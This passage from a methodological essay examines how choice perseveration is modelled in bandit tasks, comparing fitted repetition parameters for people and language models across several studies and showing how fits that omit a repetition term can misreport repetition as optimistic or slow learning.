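where F(k) is how often the player chooses k overall. The tighter the limit, the lower β becomes, and the more the player falls back on its usual action. In a bandit task the situation never changes in any obvious way, so the argument applies only if one counts the recent payoffs as part of the situation. It also leaves open whether a language model faces any comparable cost. Fitting a repetition term doesn't settle that.

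### The scaling trap

Gershman's formula puts the repetition term outside the inverse temperature, as the formulas above do. Other papers put it inside:

P(k) ∝ exp(β · [V(k) + ρ · L(k)])

For one player this is the same model, with κ = β · ρ. The values of ρ and κ are very different, though, because ρ is in units of reward. It is the number of extra points that would affect the choice as much as having made it last time. If an experimenter pays 100 coins per win instead of 1, the same behaviour gives a ρ 100 times larger and a β 100 times smaller, while κ stays the same.

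Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, use the inside version, where the inverse temperature multiplies the repetition bonus. Their human players in a four-armed task have an inverse temperature of 0.168 and a repetition bonus of 5.45. The product is 0.92 log-odds, so having just chosen an arm multiplied the odds of choosing it again by about 2.5. With four equally good arms, the probability of a repeat would be 0.45 instead of 0.25. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, add their "choice inertia" outside, so their values are already in log-odds. Their largest listed value for a language model, 1.45, should therefore be compared with 0.92. Comparing it with 5.45 would wrongly suggest that people repeat their choices far more than any of these models.

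The inside version also handles a pure repeater badly. A player who ignores rewards has β near 0, which also removes the bonus unless ρ is very large. Fits to such a player therefore tend to be unstable, and this is most likely to happen with language models that barely respond to losses.

The weight on a choice trace also depends on how the trace is scaled. Some researchers add 1 to the trace of the chosen option after each decay step, rather than moving the trace a fraction d of the way towards 1. This makes the trace 1/d times as large, so the weight must be d times as large to describe the same behaviour, a tenfold difference when d = 0.1.

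### People and language models on the same bandits

Zhang and colleagues compared language models with people on two tasks, using existing human data. In the two-armed task, each game lasted ten rounds and the arms had fixed average payoffs. The human data came from 45 people who played 20 games each. The four-armed task lasted 300 rounds, and the average payoffs drifted, so players had to keep checking arms that had once been poor. The human data for this task came from 31 men, mostly university students, in the placebo condition of a drug study.

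The researchers tested three basic models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, under two conditions. In one, they told the model to give only the number of a machine, and in the other they allowed it to "think out loud". They also tested three thinking models, which reason before they answer. They set the amount of thinking to low or high for o3-mini and switched it off or on for Gemini-2.5-Flash, while DeepSeek-R1 had no such setting. Each condition consisted of 300 two-armed games and 15 runs of the four-armed task. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it was a real human and listed the choice and reward from every earlier round.

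To estimate values, the researchers used a Kalman filter. This works like the Rescorla–Wagner rule, except that the learning rate falls as the player becomes more certain about an arm. The filter therefore tracks two quantities for each arm, an expected payoff Q and an uncertainty S. Three choice rules then build on each other:

- Rule 1: P(k) ∝ exp(β · Q(k))
- Rule 2: P(k) ∝ exp(β · [Q(k) + φ · S(k)])
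- Rule 3: P(k) ∝ exp(β · [Q(k) + φ · S(k) + ρ · L(k)])

Setting ρ to 0 turns rule 3 into rule 2, and setting φ to 0 as well gives rule 1. A positive φ means that the player seeks out uncertain arms, which psychologists call directed exploration. Zhang and colleagues estimated β, φ and ρ with a hierarchical Bayesian method, which fits a whole group while allowing its members to differ. They did not estimate the learning process but set the filter's parameters to the true properties of each task, so if a player learned faster or slower than the filter, the difference would affect the estimates of β, φ or ρ. The rules also have no term for preferring a particular machine number.

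The researchers checked the method with a parameter-recovery test, simulating players with known parameters to see whether the fit recovered them. For 100 simulated players on the four-armed task, the true average ρ was 5.450 and the estimate was 5.412, with a 90% interval from 4.893 to 5.951. The estimates of β and φ were just as close. However, the simulated players all had human-like parameters, while many of the language models had very different ones. The test also provides little evidence about how well the method works for ten-round games or for players who don't follow rule 3.

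The table gives the fitted ρ from the *Online Appendix for "Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans"*. It also gives ρ multiplied by the fitted β, which puts all the players on the same scale.

| Player | Mode | Two-armed: ρ | Two-armed: log-odds | Four-armed: ρ | Four-armed: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Answer only | 0.59 | 0.12 | 6.56 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Thinking aloud | −0.10 | −0.03 | 2.40 | 0.11 |
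| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Answer only | 1.10 | 0.29 | 10.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Thinking aloud | 1.94 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Answer only | 0.52 | 0.14 | −0.53 | −0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Thinking aloud | 2.02 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini | Low thinking | 3.91 | 1.50 | 12.08 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini | High thinking | 4.64 | 1.93 | −3.69 | −0.38 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Thinking off | 2.41 | 0.36 | 4.64 | 0.46 |
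| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Thinking on | 0.24 | 0.11 | −2.06 | −0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Thinking | 4.72 | 2.78 | −2.01 | −0.27 |
| People | | 1.08 | 0.47 | 5.45 | 0.92 |
| UCB | | 0.60 | 0.41 | −2.49 | −0.14 |
| Thompson sampling | | 0.80 | 0.18 | −4.80 | −0.14 |
| Epsilon-greedy | | 0.93 | 0.14 | 15.93 | 0.67 |

In the two-armed task, the basic models perseverated less than people when they answered directly. Gemini-2.0-Flash had a slightly higher raw ρ than people, but its inverse temperature was much lower, so the effect on its choices was only 0.29 log-odds, compared with 0.47 for people. When the models thought aloud, Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 exceeded the human value, while GPT-4o-mini was near zero. DeepSeek-R1 had by far the largest effect, at 2.78 log-odds, or odds of about 16 to 1.

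In the four-armed task, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent pattern among the language models, with ρ positive for some and negative for others, while people still tended to repeat their choices. More thinking lowered ρ in four of the five models that played in two modes. The exception, DeepSeek-V3, stayed close to zero in both. Comparing raw values of ρ would again be misleading, because Gemini-2.0-Flash has twice the human ρ but almost exactly the human log-odds.

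### The fitted bonus without any tendency to repeat

The last three rows of the table show standard bandit algorithms, none of which has a rule about repeating choices. UCB works on the same principle as UCB1 from the previous section. Thompson sampling draws an average payoff for each arm from its current posterior distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. Epsilon-greedy picks the arm with the best average so far, except on a fixed share of rounds, here 10%, when it picks an arm at random.

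All three have a positive fitted perseveration in the two-armed task, so a positive repetition parameter does not show that the chooser tends to repeat itself. With only ten rounds per game, the estimates for Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy are imprecise, and zero is within two standard deviations of both. The effect is clear in a longer simulation of 300 rounds with fixed payoffs, where the four versions of UCB that Zhang and colleagues tried have a fitted ρ between 4.7 and 6.2. Multiplied by β, that is 2.2 to 4.0 log-odds, several times the human value in either task.

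The same simulation includes epsilon-greedy learners with different rates of random choice. With no random choices, the learner is the greedy one from the previous section, and its fitted perseveration is 8.8 log-odds. Fitted perseveration falls to 1.1 when 10% of choices are random and to 0.2 when half are.

Zhang and colleagues explain that UCB and epsilon-greedy always take the arm with the highest score, so they repeat it until new observations change the ranking. A softmax rule describes this behaviour poorly. If the Kalman filter estimates nearly equal values for two arms, softmax gives each a substantial probability, but the algorithm takes the same one every time because its own averages differ slightly from the filter's. The last choice is then evidence about the algorithm's ranking that Q doesn't contain, and the fit can use that evidence only through the repetition bonus. This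 can happen with any agent whose estimates differ from the fitted ones, which surely includes language models.

The error can also go the other way. In the four-armed task, UCB and Thompson sampling have negative values, so the remark by Zhang and colleagues that all three algorithms perseverate holds only for the two-armed task. (The appendix also gives two different values of ρ for epsilon-greedy on four arms, 6.02 and 15.93. They come with different inverse temperatures, and as log-odds they are 0.78 and 0.67.)

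A comparison of predictions casts further doubt on the largest values in the table. For the two-armed task, Zhang and colleagues also fitted a probit rule, which has no repetition term but gives more weight to differences in value as the player becomes more certain. They scored each rule by the average log-probability it gave to choices left out of the fit, where a score closer to zero is better. The probit rule predicted the two models with the most extreme fitted perseveration better than rule 3 did, scoring −0.168 against −0.195 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.178 against −0.229 for o3-mini with high thinking. These models probably became more decisive as each game went on, which produces runs of the same choice. For the three basic models answering directly, adding the repetition term to rule 2 improved the score by at most 0.001.

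The low φ values in the four-armed task need just as much care, because the uncertainty term in these rules, S, is a record of past choices. The Kalman filter lowers S for an arm when the player chooses it and raises S while the player chooses other arms, regardless of the payoffs. S is in effect an inverted choice trace, so a negative φ favours the arms the player has chosen often and recently. Every language model in the four-armed task has a negative φ, from −2.5 to −10.5, whereas the human value is 0.88.

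For GPT-4o-mini answering directly, β · φ is −0.75 per unit of S. With the noise levels that Zhang and colleagues state, S is about 2 for an arm the player chooses constantly and approaches 9 for one it has abandoned. At equal expected payoff, the familiar arm therefore has an advantage of about 5 log-odds, far more than the 0.62 from the repetition bonus. Perseveration that builds up gradually would appear in φ, so a small ρ doesn't rule it out. But a negative φ doesn't establish perseveration either, because UCB, which seeks out uncertain arms by design, has a φ of −10.0 in this task. The algorithms assume that payoffs stay fixed, so they are slow to return to arms that have improved, and in their choices this looks the same as a dislike of uncertainty.

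The two terms also affect each other's estimates. For the human players, φ was 0.16 under rule 2, about one standard deviation from zero. Under rule 3, which adds a separate term for repeating the last choice, φ rose to 0.88. People in this task apparently both explored uncertain arms and repeated their choices, and the two tendencies nearly cancelled out in the estimate of φ when the model had no repetition term.

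### Choice inertia in 38 agents

Guiomar and colleagues used a task in which sampling an option earns nothing. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the one that favours red. In each round, up to three buttons may be unavailable, which helps distinguish following the evidence from persisting with one button. The researchers fitted the same behavioural model to 38 agents: 46 people pooled as one agent, an optimal player, and 36 combinations of a language model and a reasoning setting.

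Their sampling rule adds four terms on the log-odds scale: the accumulated evidence for each button, a fixed preference for certain letters, an inertia bonus γ for the most recent valid choice, and a penalty for unavailable buttons. The separate letter preference is a clear improvement on the rules above, and many models had strong preferences. GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort had a fitted weight of 0.59 for button A and 0.02 for button D.

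Eight models played at both low and high reasoning effort.

| Model | γ at low effort | γ at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.45 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.05 | 0.09 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.05 | 0.05 |

More reasoning reduced inertia in seven of the models, in several cases to almost zero. Grok 3 mini was already at 0.05, the lowest value the fit allowed, and Claude Sonnet 4 was also at that minimum. GPT-4o-mini, which answered with a single token, had an inertia of 1.11. Guiomar and colleagues found the largest values among models that did poorly at the task.

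The human value was 0.059, also almost at the lower limit of 0.05, although people had 0.92 log-odds of perseveration in the four-armed bandit. The tasks and fitted models differ in too many ways to say why. With such different human results, there is no single human level of perseveration to compare a language model with. An agent that tended to alternate would also come out at 0.05, because the estimate cannot go lower.

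The optimal player provides the same kind of control as the bandit algorithms. It always samples the available button most likely to be the biased one and has no rule about repetition, yet its fitted inertia is 0.646, higher than that of most models in the table. The likely reason is that the behavioural model gives evidence little weight early in a game and more later on. Suppose the first of 15 samples comes up red. With the optimal player's fitted values and all four buttons available, the evidence alone gives a probability of only 0.31 for sampling that button again, whereas the real optimal player always does so. The inertia bonus raises the probability to 0.46. Values around 0.6, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, are therefore weak evidence of perseveration. GPT-5's drop from 1.45 to 0.05 is more convincing evidence of a change in behaviour, though what changed may not be inertia.

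### Stickiness in rock-paper-scissors

The studies described so far fitted models that researchers had written beforehand. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had a program write the models instead. Their data came from 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple computer opponents, each with a pattern that a player could exploit. The human dataset covers 411 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B each played 20 games against every opponent.

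The search used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly edits short Python programs and keeps the better ones. A good program had to be simple and predict a player's next move. For each player, the researchers then picked the simplest program whose predictions were nearly as good as the best program's. They didn't require a repetition term, so its appearance means that it helped with prediction.

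According to the paper's summary, stickiness appears in the programs for people, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT OSS 120B, but not in the one for GPT 5.1. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't match its printed program, which favours switching because it subtracts a positive amount from the last move's score and adds the same amount to the other two. The summary lists both stickiness and a switching bias for GPT OSS 120B. If both apply to the same move, only their net effect matters.

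This leaves people and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the clearer cases, but they are not directly comparable. The human program multiplies its stickiness bonus by an inverse temperature that changes from round to round, while the Gemini program adds its bonus after that scaling step. As printed, the human program appears to give the bonus to the move from two rounds earlier rather than the latest one. Both programs allow the weight to be negative, so the presence of the term doesn't by itself mean that the player tended to repeat moves.

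Gemini 2.5 Pro's program also contains a term for the tendency to play whatever beats one's own last move, which Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues list under "cognitive biases". But this is the right reply to one of the 15 opponents, which usually copies the player's last move. The term may therefore describe either a bias or a correct inference about that opponent. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about behaviour, not as accounts of how the players really decide.

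## How a fit without that term reports repetition as learning

When a player learns from rewards but also tends to repeat its choices, a model fitted with only reward learning can explain the extra repeats through a higher learning rate for good outcomes than for bad ones, a low learning rate, or a high inverse temperature. Someone reading the results would call the player optimistic, slow to learn, or decisive, even though its learning may be ordinary.

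### Asymmetric learning contains a repetition bonus

Asymmetric learning means different learning rates for better-than-expected and worse-than-expected outcomes. Write α₊ and α₋ for the two rates and δ for the prediction error. The chosen option's value then changes by α₊ · δ when δ is positive and by α₋ · δ when it is negative. Now let m be the average of the two rates and h half the gap between them:

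m = (α₊ + α₋) / 2

h = (α₊ − α₋) / 2

In both cases,

change in V = m · δ + h · |δ|

When δ is positive, |δ| equals δ, and the right-hand side is (m + h) · δ, which equals α₊ · δ. When δ is negative, |δ| equals −δ, and the right-hand side is (m − h) · δ, which equals α₋ · δ.

The first part is ordinary learning at a single rate. If α₊ exceeds α₋, the second part raises only the chosen option's value, after both wins and losses, so it acts as a bonus for having been chosen. The softmax rule multiplies values by β, so the bonus adds β · h · |δ| to the log-odds of choosing that option next.

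With outcomes of 0 and 1 and a current value of 0.5, the prediction error δ is +0.5 or −0.5. If β = 5, a bonus of 1 log-odds then needs h = 0.4, for example learning rates of 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. If both arms start at 0.5, a player with these two rates makes its second choice exactly like one with a single rate of 0.5 and a stickiness parameter κ of 1. Both stay with probability 0.90 after a win and 0.44 after a loss. Without the stickiness, the single-rate player would stay with probability 0.78 after a win and 0.22 after a loss.

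A stickiness of one log-odds is modest, close to the 0.92 for people in the four-armed bandit of the previous section. But learning rates of 0.9 and 0.1 would be a striking result, because they would mean that the player learns nine times as much from good surprises as from bad ones.

Kentaro Katahira identified this artefact in 2018. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* describes how he simulated players with one learning rate and a choice trace, then fitted a model with two learning rates and no trace. The two fitted rates differed, even though the simulated players had only one.

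The overlap is even greater when the player also sees what the other option would have paid. Researchers' models then usually update both values. *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, by Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, defines confirmation bias as a higher learning rate for any outcome that supports the choice, including a worse-than-expected outcome for the unchosen option. The same algebra gives a change of m · δ − h · |δ| for the unchosen option. Every choice therefore raises the chosen option's value and lowers the other's, in addition to the changes the outcomes themselves produce.

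Asymmetric learning and perseveration can also substitute for each other in earning rewards. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024) evolved populations of 1,000 simulated players that could have both mechanisms. The players faced bandits with one arm rewarded 75% of the time and another rewarded 25% of the time. In each of 200 generations, the best 5% left two descendants and the worst 5% left none. When players began with equal learning rates and no weight on past choices, a higher learning rate for better-than-expected outcomes evolved in all 100 runs, and a tendency to repeat choices evolved in 64. When they began with the higher rate already in place, a tendency to repeat never evolved, apparently because it gave no further benefit to players whose learning rates already favored repeating.

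### Where the match breaks down

The two players above match exactly only on the second choice. The table gives each player's log-odds of choosing X again on the third, assuming both chose X the first two times.

| Outcomes of the two choices of X | One rate of 0.5, κ = 1 | Rates of 0.9 and 0.1, κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Win, then win | 2.875 | 2.475 |
| Loss, then win | 1.625 | 2.225 |
| Win, then loss | 0.375 | 1.775 |
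| Loss, then loss | −0.875 | −0.475 |

The players differ most after a win followed by a loss, when the sticky player stays with probability 0.59 and the asymmetric one with probability 0.86. The win had raised the asymmetric player's V(X) to 0.95, so the loss was a large surprise. Because the bonus grows with the surprise, it adds 1.9 log-odds after that loss but would have added only 0.1 after a second win, whereas one-step stickiness adds the same amount every time.

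They also differ once the player leaves X. In Hoxha and colleagues' equations, with a decay rate of 0.4, five choices of Y reduce the choice trace of X to 8% of its former level, while V(X) doesn't change and still includes what asymmetric learning added. The asymmetric model therefore predicts more returns to X than a perseverating player is likely to make.

### Slow learning and high decisiveness

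A fit with one learning rate can't express the bonus in this way, but it has two other parameters that can be adjusted. In the five-trial log from the first section, the reward learner with β = 5 chose X again after its final loss with probability 0.75. Doubling β to 10 raises this to 0.90, the same as for a player who repeats nine choices out of ten. A higher β can have this effect only after an arm has given a reward, because β multiplies an existing lead in learned value.

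A low learning rate preserves more of X's lead after a loss. The last loss halves V(X) at α = 0.5 but reduces it by only a tenth at α = 0.1. Slow learning also makes the initial lead smaller, since three wins raise V(X) only to 0.64, so β has to rise as well. With α = 0.1 and β = 18.5, the learner gives X the same probability of 0.97 on trial 5 as before, and then 0.91 after the loss.

*Examinations of Biases by Model Misspecification and Parameter Reliability* (Toyama, Katahira and Kunisato, 2023) found this combination in people. Its 453 online participants chose between two monsters in two blocks of 100 trials. Each trial showed which monster carried a 15-point win and which carried a 15-point loss. The models had separate learning rates for wins and losses, but neither rate depended on the sign of the prediction error, so the models could not fit repetition through the asymmetry described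 above. The table gives median estimates from the first session, for the block in which wins were predictable and losses were random.

| Parameter | Without a choice trace | With a choice trace |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for wins | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Learning rate for losses | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Inverse temperature | 6.84 | 4.10 |

Toyama and colleagues then simulated players with known parameters. When they fitted a model without a trace, a trace weight of 2 in the simulated players, close to the participants' median, was enough to halve the estimated learning rates. Larger weights more than doubled the estimated inverse temperature.

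To see which parameter is affected first, they held one at its true value and fitted the other. The learning rate still came out too low when the inverse temperature was fixed, but fixing the learning rate removed much of the error in the inverse temperature. Their explanation is that a low learning rate keeps the order of the values stable, and the inverse temperature then rises to compensate for the smaller differences between them. The inverse temperature also rose directly when one arm was clearly and permanently better, because repeating a choice is then almost the same as following its value.

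Perseveration also makes the effect of rewards seem to last longer than it does. A win makes the player choose X, and having chosen X makes it choose X again. The win therefore still predicts choices long after its direct effect on V(X) has faded. To reproduce this, a model that contains only rewards needs a long memory, which means a low learning rate.

Both models predicted almost perfectly how often people chose the better monster, so a learning curve would not have revealed the problem. But the model without a trace predicted too few stays after wins and too many shifts after losses, so comparing predicted and observed win-stay and lose-shift rates is a more useful check.

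Leaving out the term can also create a false difference in learning rate between conditions. Earlier studies reported that people learn faster from outcomes whose probabilities keep changing. Toyama and colleagues replicated this with a model that had no trace of past choices, but the effect size fell from 0.055 to 0.010 when they added one. They found the same pattern in simulated players whose learning rates were identical in both conditions. They don't conclude that the original finding is false, because another group found it with a model that included past choices.

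The exact sizes of these errors may not carry over to language models, because Toyama and colleagues excluded 33 people for choosing the same monster on more than 90% of the trials in a block, whereas language models in the equal-payoff bandit put at least 80% of their choices on one option in most runs. I still expect comparisons between models to be distorted in the same way as comparisons between people. Two models that learn equally fast but repeat to different degrees would seem to have different learning rates.

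### Where the values start

Every fit needs a starting value for each option, which researchers usually fix without much discussion. Suppose both arms start at 0 and a loss counts as 0. A loss on an untried arm then produces no prediction error, so the arm's value stays at 0. The first win raises the value to α. Later losses shrink it but never bring it back to 0, so it stays above the value of an untried arm however many losses follow.

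With α = 0.1, β = 20 and both arms' values starting at 0, a player who has had one win and then three losses on X chooses it again with probability 0.81. If both values start at 0.5, that probability is 0.12.

Coding a loss as −1 removes this effect, because 0 is then halfway between the two outcomes. Learning from outcomes of −1 and 1 with a start of 0 produces the same choices as learning from 0 and 1 with a start of 0.5, if β is half as large in the first case. The meaning of a zero starting value therefore depends on the outcomes. In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, a win added 10 points and a loss subtracted 10, so zero was neutral, but in a bandit where a loss means finding nothing, zero is the worst outcome.

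Ni, Sun and Li (2023), in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, examined how assuming the wrong starting value affects estimates of the two learning rates. They simulated players with five starting values and seven pairs of learning rates, then fitted a model that fixed the starting value at 0.5. When players started below 0.5, the fit overestimated α₊ and underestimated α₋, because the first wins produced larger prediction errors than the model assumed. Some players with equal rates therefore looked optimistic. When players started above 0.5, the fit underestimated α₊ and overestimated α₋.

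The conclusion about people also depended on whether the starting value was fixed or estimated. With it fixed at 0.5, Ni and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two learning rates when participants played for gains. When they estimated it for each person, participants seemed to learn faster from bad surprises. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated starting values averaged 0.17 in one experiment and 0.01 in the other.

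However, none of the four main models in that comparison had a repetition term. With a low starting value, a single win can keep a player on an arm, so the low estimates may reflect perseveration. If so, the finding of faster learning from bad surprises is also doubtful.

### A player that repeats nine choices out of ten

Suppose a player ignores rewards and repeats its last choice 90% of the time, and both arms win half the time. A standard fit can be solved exactly for the second choice, because the player has tried only one arm, once. The table gives the parameters that best predict that choice, averaged over many such players.

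| Fitted model | Best parameters | Predicted staying after a win | Predicted staying after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learning rate, start at 0.5 | β = 0, any α | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One learning rate, start at 0 | α · β = 2.20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Two learning rates, start at 0.5 | α₋ = 0, α₊ · β = 4.39 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The true probability of staying is 0.9 in every case. With one learning rate and a starting value of 0.5, a loss lowers an option's value exactly as much as a win raises it, so the best-fitting model chooses at random even though the player usually repeats its last choice. Starting at zero or adding a second learning rate lets the model keep the effect of wins and drop the effect of losses, but with either change the probability of staying after a first loss still can't exceed 0.5.

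The model with two rates keeps working while the player stays on its first arm. With α₊ = 1, α₋ = 0 and β = 4.39, the first win raises the arm's value to 1, no loss lowers it, and every later repeat gets a probability of 0.9. After the player switches, the model gives staying on the second arm a probability of only 0.1 until that arm wins. Both arms then have a value of 1 permanently, so the model gives each a probability of 0.5 on every further choice.

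This happens with other learning rates as well. Because this player ignores rewards, the arm it is choosing is equally likely to have the higher or the lower value once the starting values have worn off, whether the model has one learning rate or two. A positive β then improves predictions as often as it worsens them, but a confident wrong prediction lowers the log-probability more than a confident correct one raises it, so the best β is close to 0.

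A 90% repeater makes about ten switches in 100 trials, so the starting values matter mainly in the early part of its log. A fit to a long log should therefore give a low inverse temperature and learning rates that mean very little. A false asymmetry between learning rates is more likely in short blocks with new options, which human experiments often use. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, for example, presented each pair of options 24 times per session.

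More extreme repetition gives different results again. Take a player who chooses X 100 times in a row when both arms win 25% of the time:

- With one learning rate and a start of 0, every increase in β improves the fit after the first win. The estimate climbs to whatever upper limit the researcher has set, and the player looks perfectly decisive.
- With one learning rate and a start of 0.5, V(X) sinks towards 0.25, below the value of the untried Y. Unless X happened to win unusually often early on, the best β is near 0, and the player looks random.
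- With two learning rates and a start of 0.5, V(X) settles at an average of α₊ / (α₊ + 3α₋). This is above 0.5 only if α₊ is more than three times α₋, so the player looks strongly optimistic.

Players who both repeat choices and respond to rewards are harder to mistake for random players. Rewards predict some of their choices, which keeps β above 0, and a low α₋ or a low overall learning rate then improves the prediction of stays after losses. Toyama and colleagues simulated such players, which is why the fitted inverse temperatures were too high instead of near 0.

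### Katahira's test with two past rewards

Katahira also proposed a test for asymmetric learning that doesn't require fitting a learning rule. As Vidal-Perez and colleagues describe it, the researcher takes the trials on which a player has chosen the same option twice in a row, and uses a logistic regression to predict whether the player will choose it a third time. The predictors are the latest reward, the reward before it, and their product. The coefficient on the product is the interaction, which measures whether the latest outcome changes the earlier one's effect on the next choice.

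In the table of two-choice histories above, changing the earlier outcome from a loss to a win adds 0.25 to the asymmetric player's log-odds of staying when the latest outcome is a win, and 2.25 when it is a loss. The effects differ because the player learns from wins at a rate of 0.9, which overwrites most of the old value, and from losses at a rate of 0.1, which leaves most of it in place. The interaction is the first effect minus the second, or −2. For the sticky player, both effects are 1.25 and the interaction is 0, because the stickiness adds the same amount in all four rows. A negative interaction should therefore indicate a higher learning rate for good surprises.

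Vidal-Perez and colleagues checked this with simulated players who had one learning rate and different amounts of perseveration. On a reversal task like Katahira's, with arms rewarded 70% and 30% of the time and four reversals, players who tended to repeat showed no false interaction, as Katahira had found, but players who tended to alternate showed a negative one. On an ordinary bandit with arms rewarded 25% and 75% of the time and no reversals, every level of perseveration produced a negative interaction, so the test can indicate asymmetric learning in players who have none.

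One likely reason is that recent wins are more common on the good arm, which the player may prefer anyway. The same problem can distort win-stay and lose-shift. Suppose a player stays on the 75% arm with probability 0.95 and on the 25% arm with probability 0.60, whatever the last two outcomes were, and 80% of its repeated choices are on the good arm. It will then stay after 94% of double wins, 88% of mixed pairs and 71% of double losses. On the log-odds scale, this gives an interaction of −0.34 between the two outcomes, although neither affected the player's choices. Reversals weaken the link between recent wins and a long-standing preference, which may be why Katahira's task was less vulnerable.

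Researchers have also inferred asymmetric learning from two simpler behavioural signs, a strong preference between two equally good arms and slow adaptation after a reversal. Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that perseveration produces both. Wang and colleagues gave language models both kinds of task, one with equally good arms and one with reversals, so neither sign in their results is enough by itself to distinguish asymmetric learning from perseveration.

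### The reverse error

Adding a repetition term while keeping a single learning rate can cause the opposite mistake. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* simulated players who learned at a rate of 0.5 from good surprises and 0.2 from bad ones, with no tendency to repeat. A model with one learning rate and a choice trace gave these players a positive trace weight, as if they perseverated. Swapping the two rates gave a negative weight, as if the players avoided their recent choices. Both results follow from the algebra, because swapping the rates changes the sign of h. A positive stickiness parameter in a model with one learning rate is therefore ambiguous too. The false perseveration was most consistent when players saw the outcomes of both options. The average trace weight was about 108 standard errors above zero in that case, compared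 with 13 when they saw only the outcome of their own choice.

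## Published language-model fits that left repetition out

Several groups have fitted learning models to language models' choices without a term for repetition, so the errors described in the previous section could affect their results. In the best-known of these studies, Schubert and colleagues concluded that language models learn far more from good surprises than from bad ones. Published averages can show that repetition would produce the same estimates, but only refitting the individual choices with a repetition term could show whether it did. Nobody appears to have published such a refit, although the code or data for most of these experiments are public. Zhang and colleagues included a repetition term in their fits, but they used other tasks, so their results don't show whether repetition affected these estimates.

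### Claude's optimistic learning rates

In their 2024 preprint, Schubert and colleagues estimated that Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, had a learning rate of 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse-than-expected ones. The published version lists the model as Claude-1.2 and the rates as 0.86 and 0.08.

Claude played in four imaginary casinos with two slot machines each. Both machines paid 25% of the time in one casino and 75% of the time in another, and the other two casinos had one machine of each kind. A win was worth half a dollar and a loss nothing. Each of the 50 runs had 24 visits to every casino, in random order. Schubert and colleagues fitted two Rescorla–Wagner models to each run, one with a single learning rate and one with two, and started all values at the average reward. The two-rate model had an average posterior probability of 0.94, a score that rewards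 accurate predictions and penalises extra parameters. They describe Claude as having an optimism bias, meaning that it learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones.

These rates describe a very persistent player. If a win counts as 1 and values start at 0.5, a first win raises a machine's value to 0.93, and it then takes eight losses in a row to bring it below that of an untried machine. A machine that pays 25% of the time settles at an average value of 0.78, about three times its true value. Once a machine has paid, the fitted player therefore behaves much like one who repeats choices regardless of outcome. The two differ before the first win, because a first loss lowers the machine's value to 0.46. The fitted player should then lean slightly towards the other machine, whereas a repeater should choose the same one again.

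Repetition could explain a great deal in this task if the model picks whichever of the two available letters occurs more often in the history. Copying the last line of the prompt can't explain much, because that line concerned a different casino about three-quarters of the time.

A preference for certain letters could also explain a higher learning rate for good surprises. Schubert and colleagues left out I and U because Claude favoured them, and X, Y and Z because it avoided them, but weaker preferences among the remaining letters may have survived. Random labels balance these preferences only across runs, and the researchers fitted each run separately. Whichever letter is favoured, the preference can produce a higher rate for good surprises in any run, so averaging over runs wouldn't cancel the error.

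The asymmetry also appeared in seven other models, including GPT-4 and four versions of Llama 2, and in casinos with three or four machines. Both explanations predict this if language models generally repeat themselves. Among the Llama models, the gap between the two rates was about 0.27 smaller at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and 0.21 larger in the versions trained on human feedback. The effect of size fits the copying explanation fairly well, since Schmied and colleagues also found a much weaker frequency bias in a larger model, but two sizes from one model family are weak evidence.

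### Unchosen machines and other people's choices

In a second experiment, half the casinos also showed Claude what the other machine would have paid. For the unchosen machine, the learning rate was higher for bad surprises than for good ones, the reverse of the asymmetry for the chosen machine. A model with two learning rates, one for outcomes that supported the choice and one for outcomes that contradicted it, did better than a model with four. Schubert and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias.

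Perseveration also predicts the reversal, because both halves of the pattern raise the chosen machine's value relative to the other's after every choice. It predicts the simpler model's success too, since a single tendency to repeat can be captured by a single gap between learning rates. The second experiment therefore adds little to the first as evidence of biased learning.

The format of the history counts against the simplest form of copying as an explanation for Claude's persistence. Each entry named the machine Claude had played and then the one it had not, so both letters appeared equally often and the unchosen letter was always the more recent. Copying the most frequent letter would have produced no preference, and copying the latest letter would have made Claude switch machines every time. Its persistence must have depended on something else, such as the words "you played" or the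 payoffs.

The third experiment included visits on which the prompt said "someone else played". Claude's fitted learning rates for its own choices were 0.36 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. A single rate was enough for the other player's choices. Schubert and colleagues conclude that asymmetric learning disappears when the prompt doesn't present the choice as the model's own.

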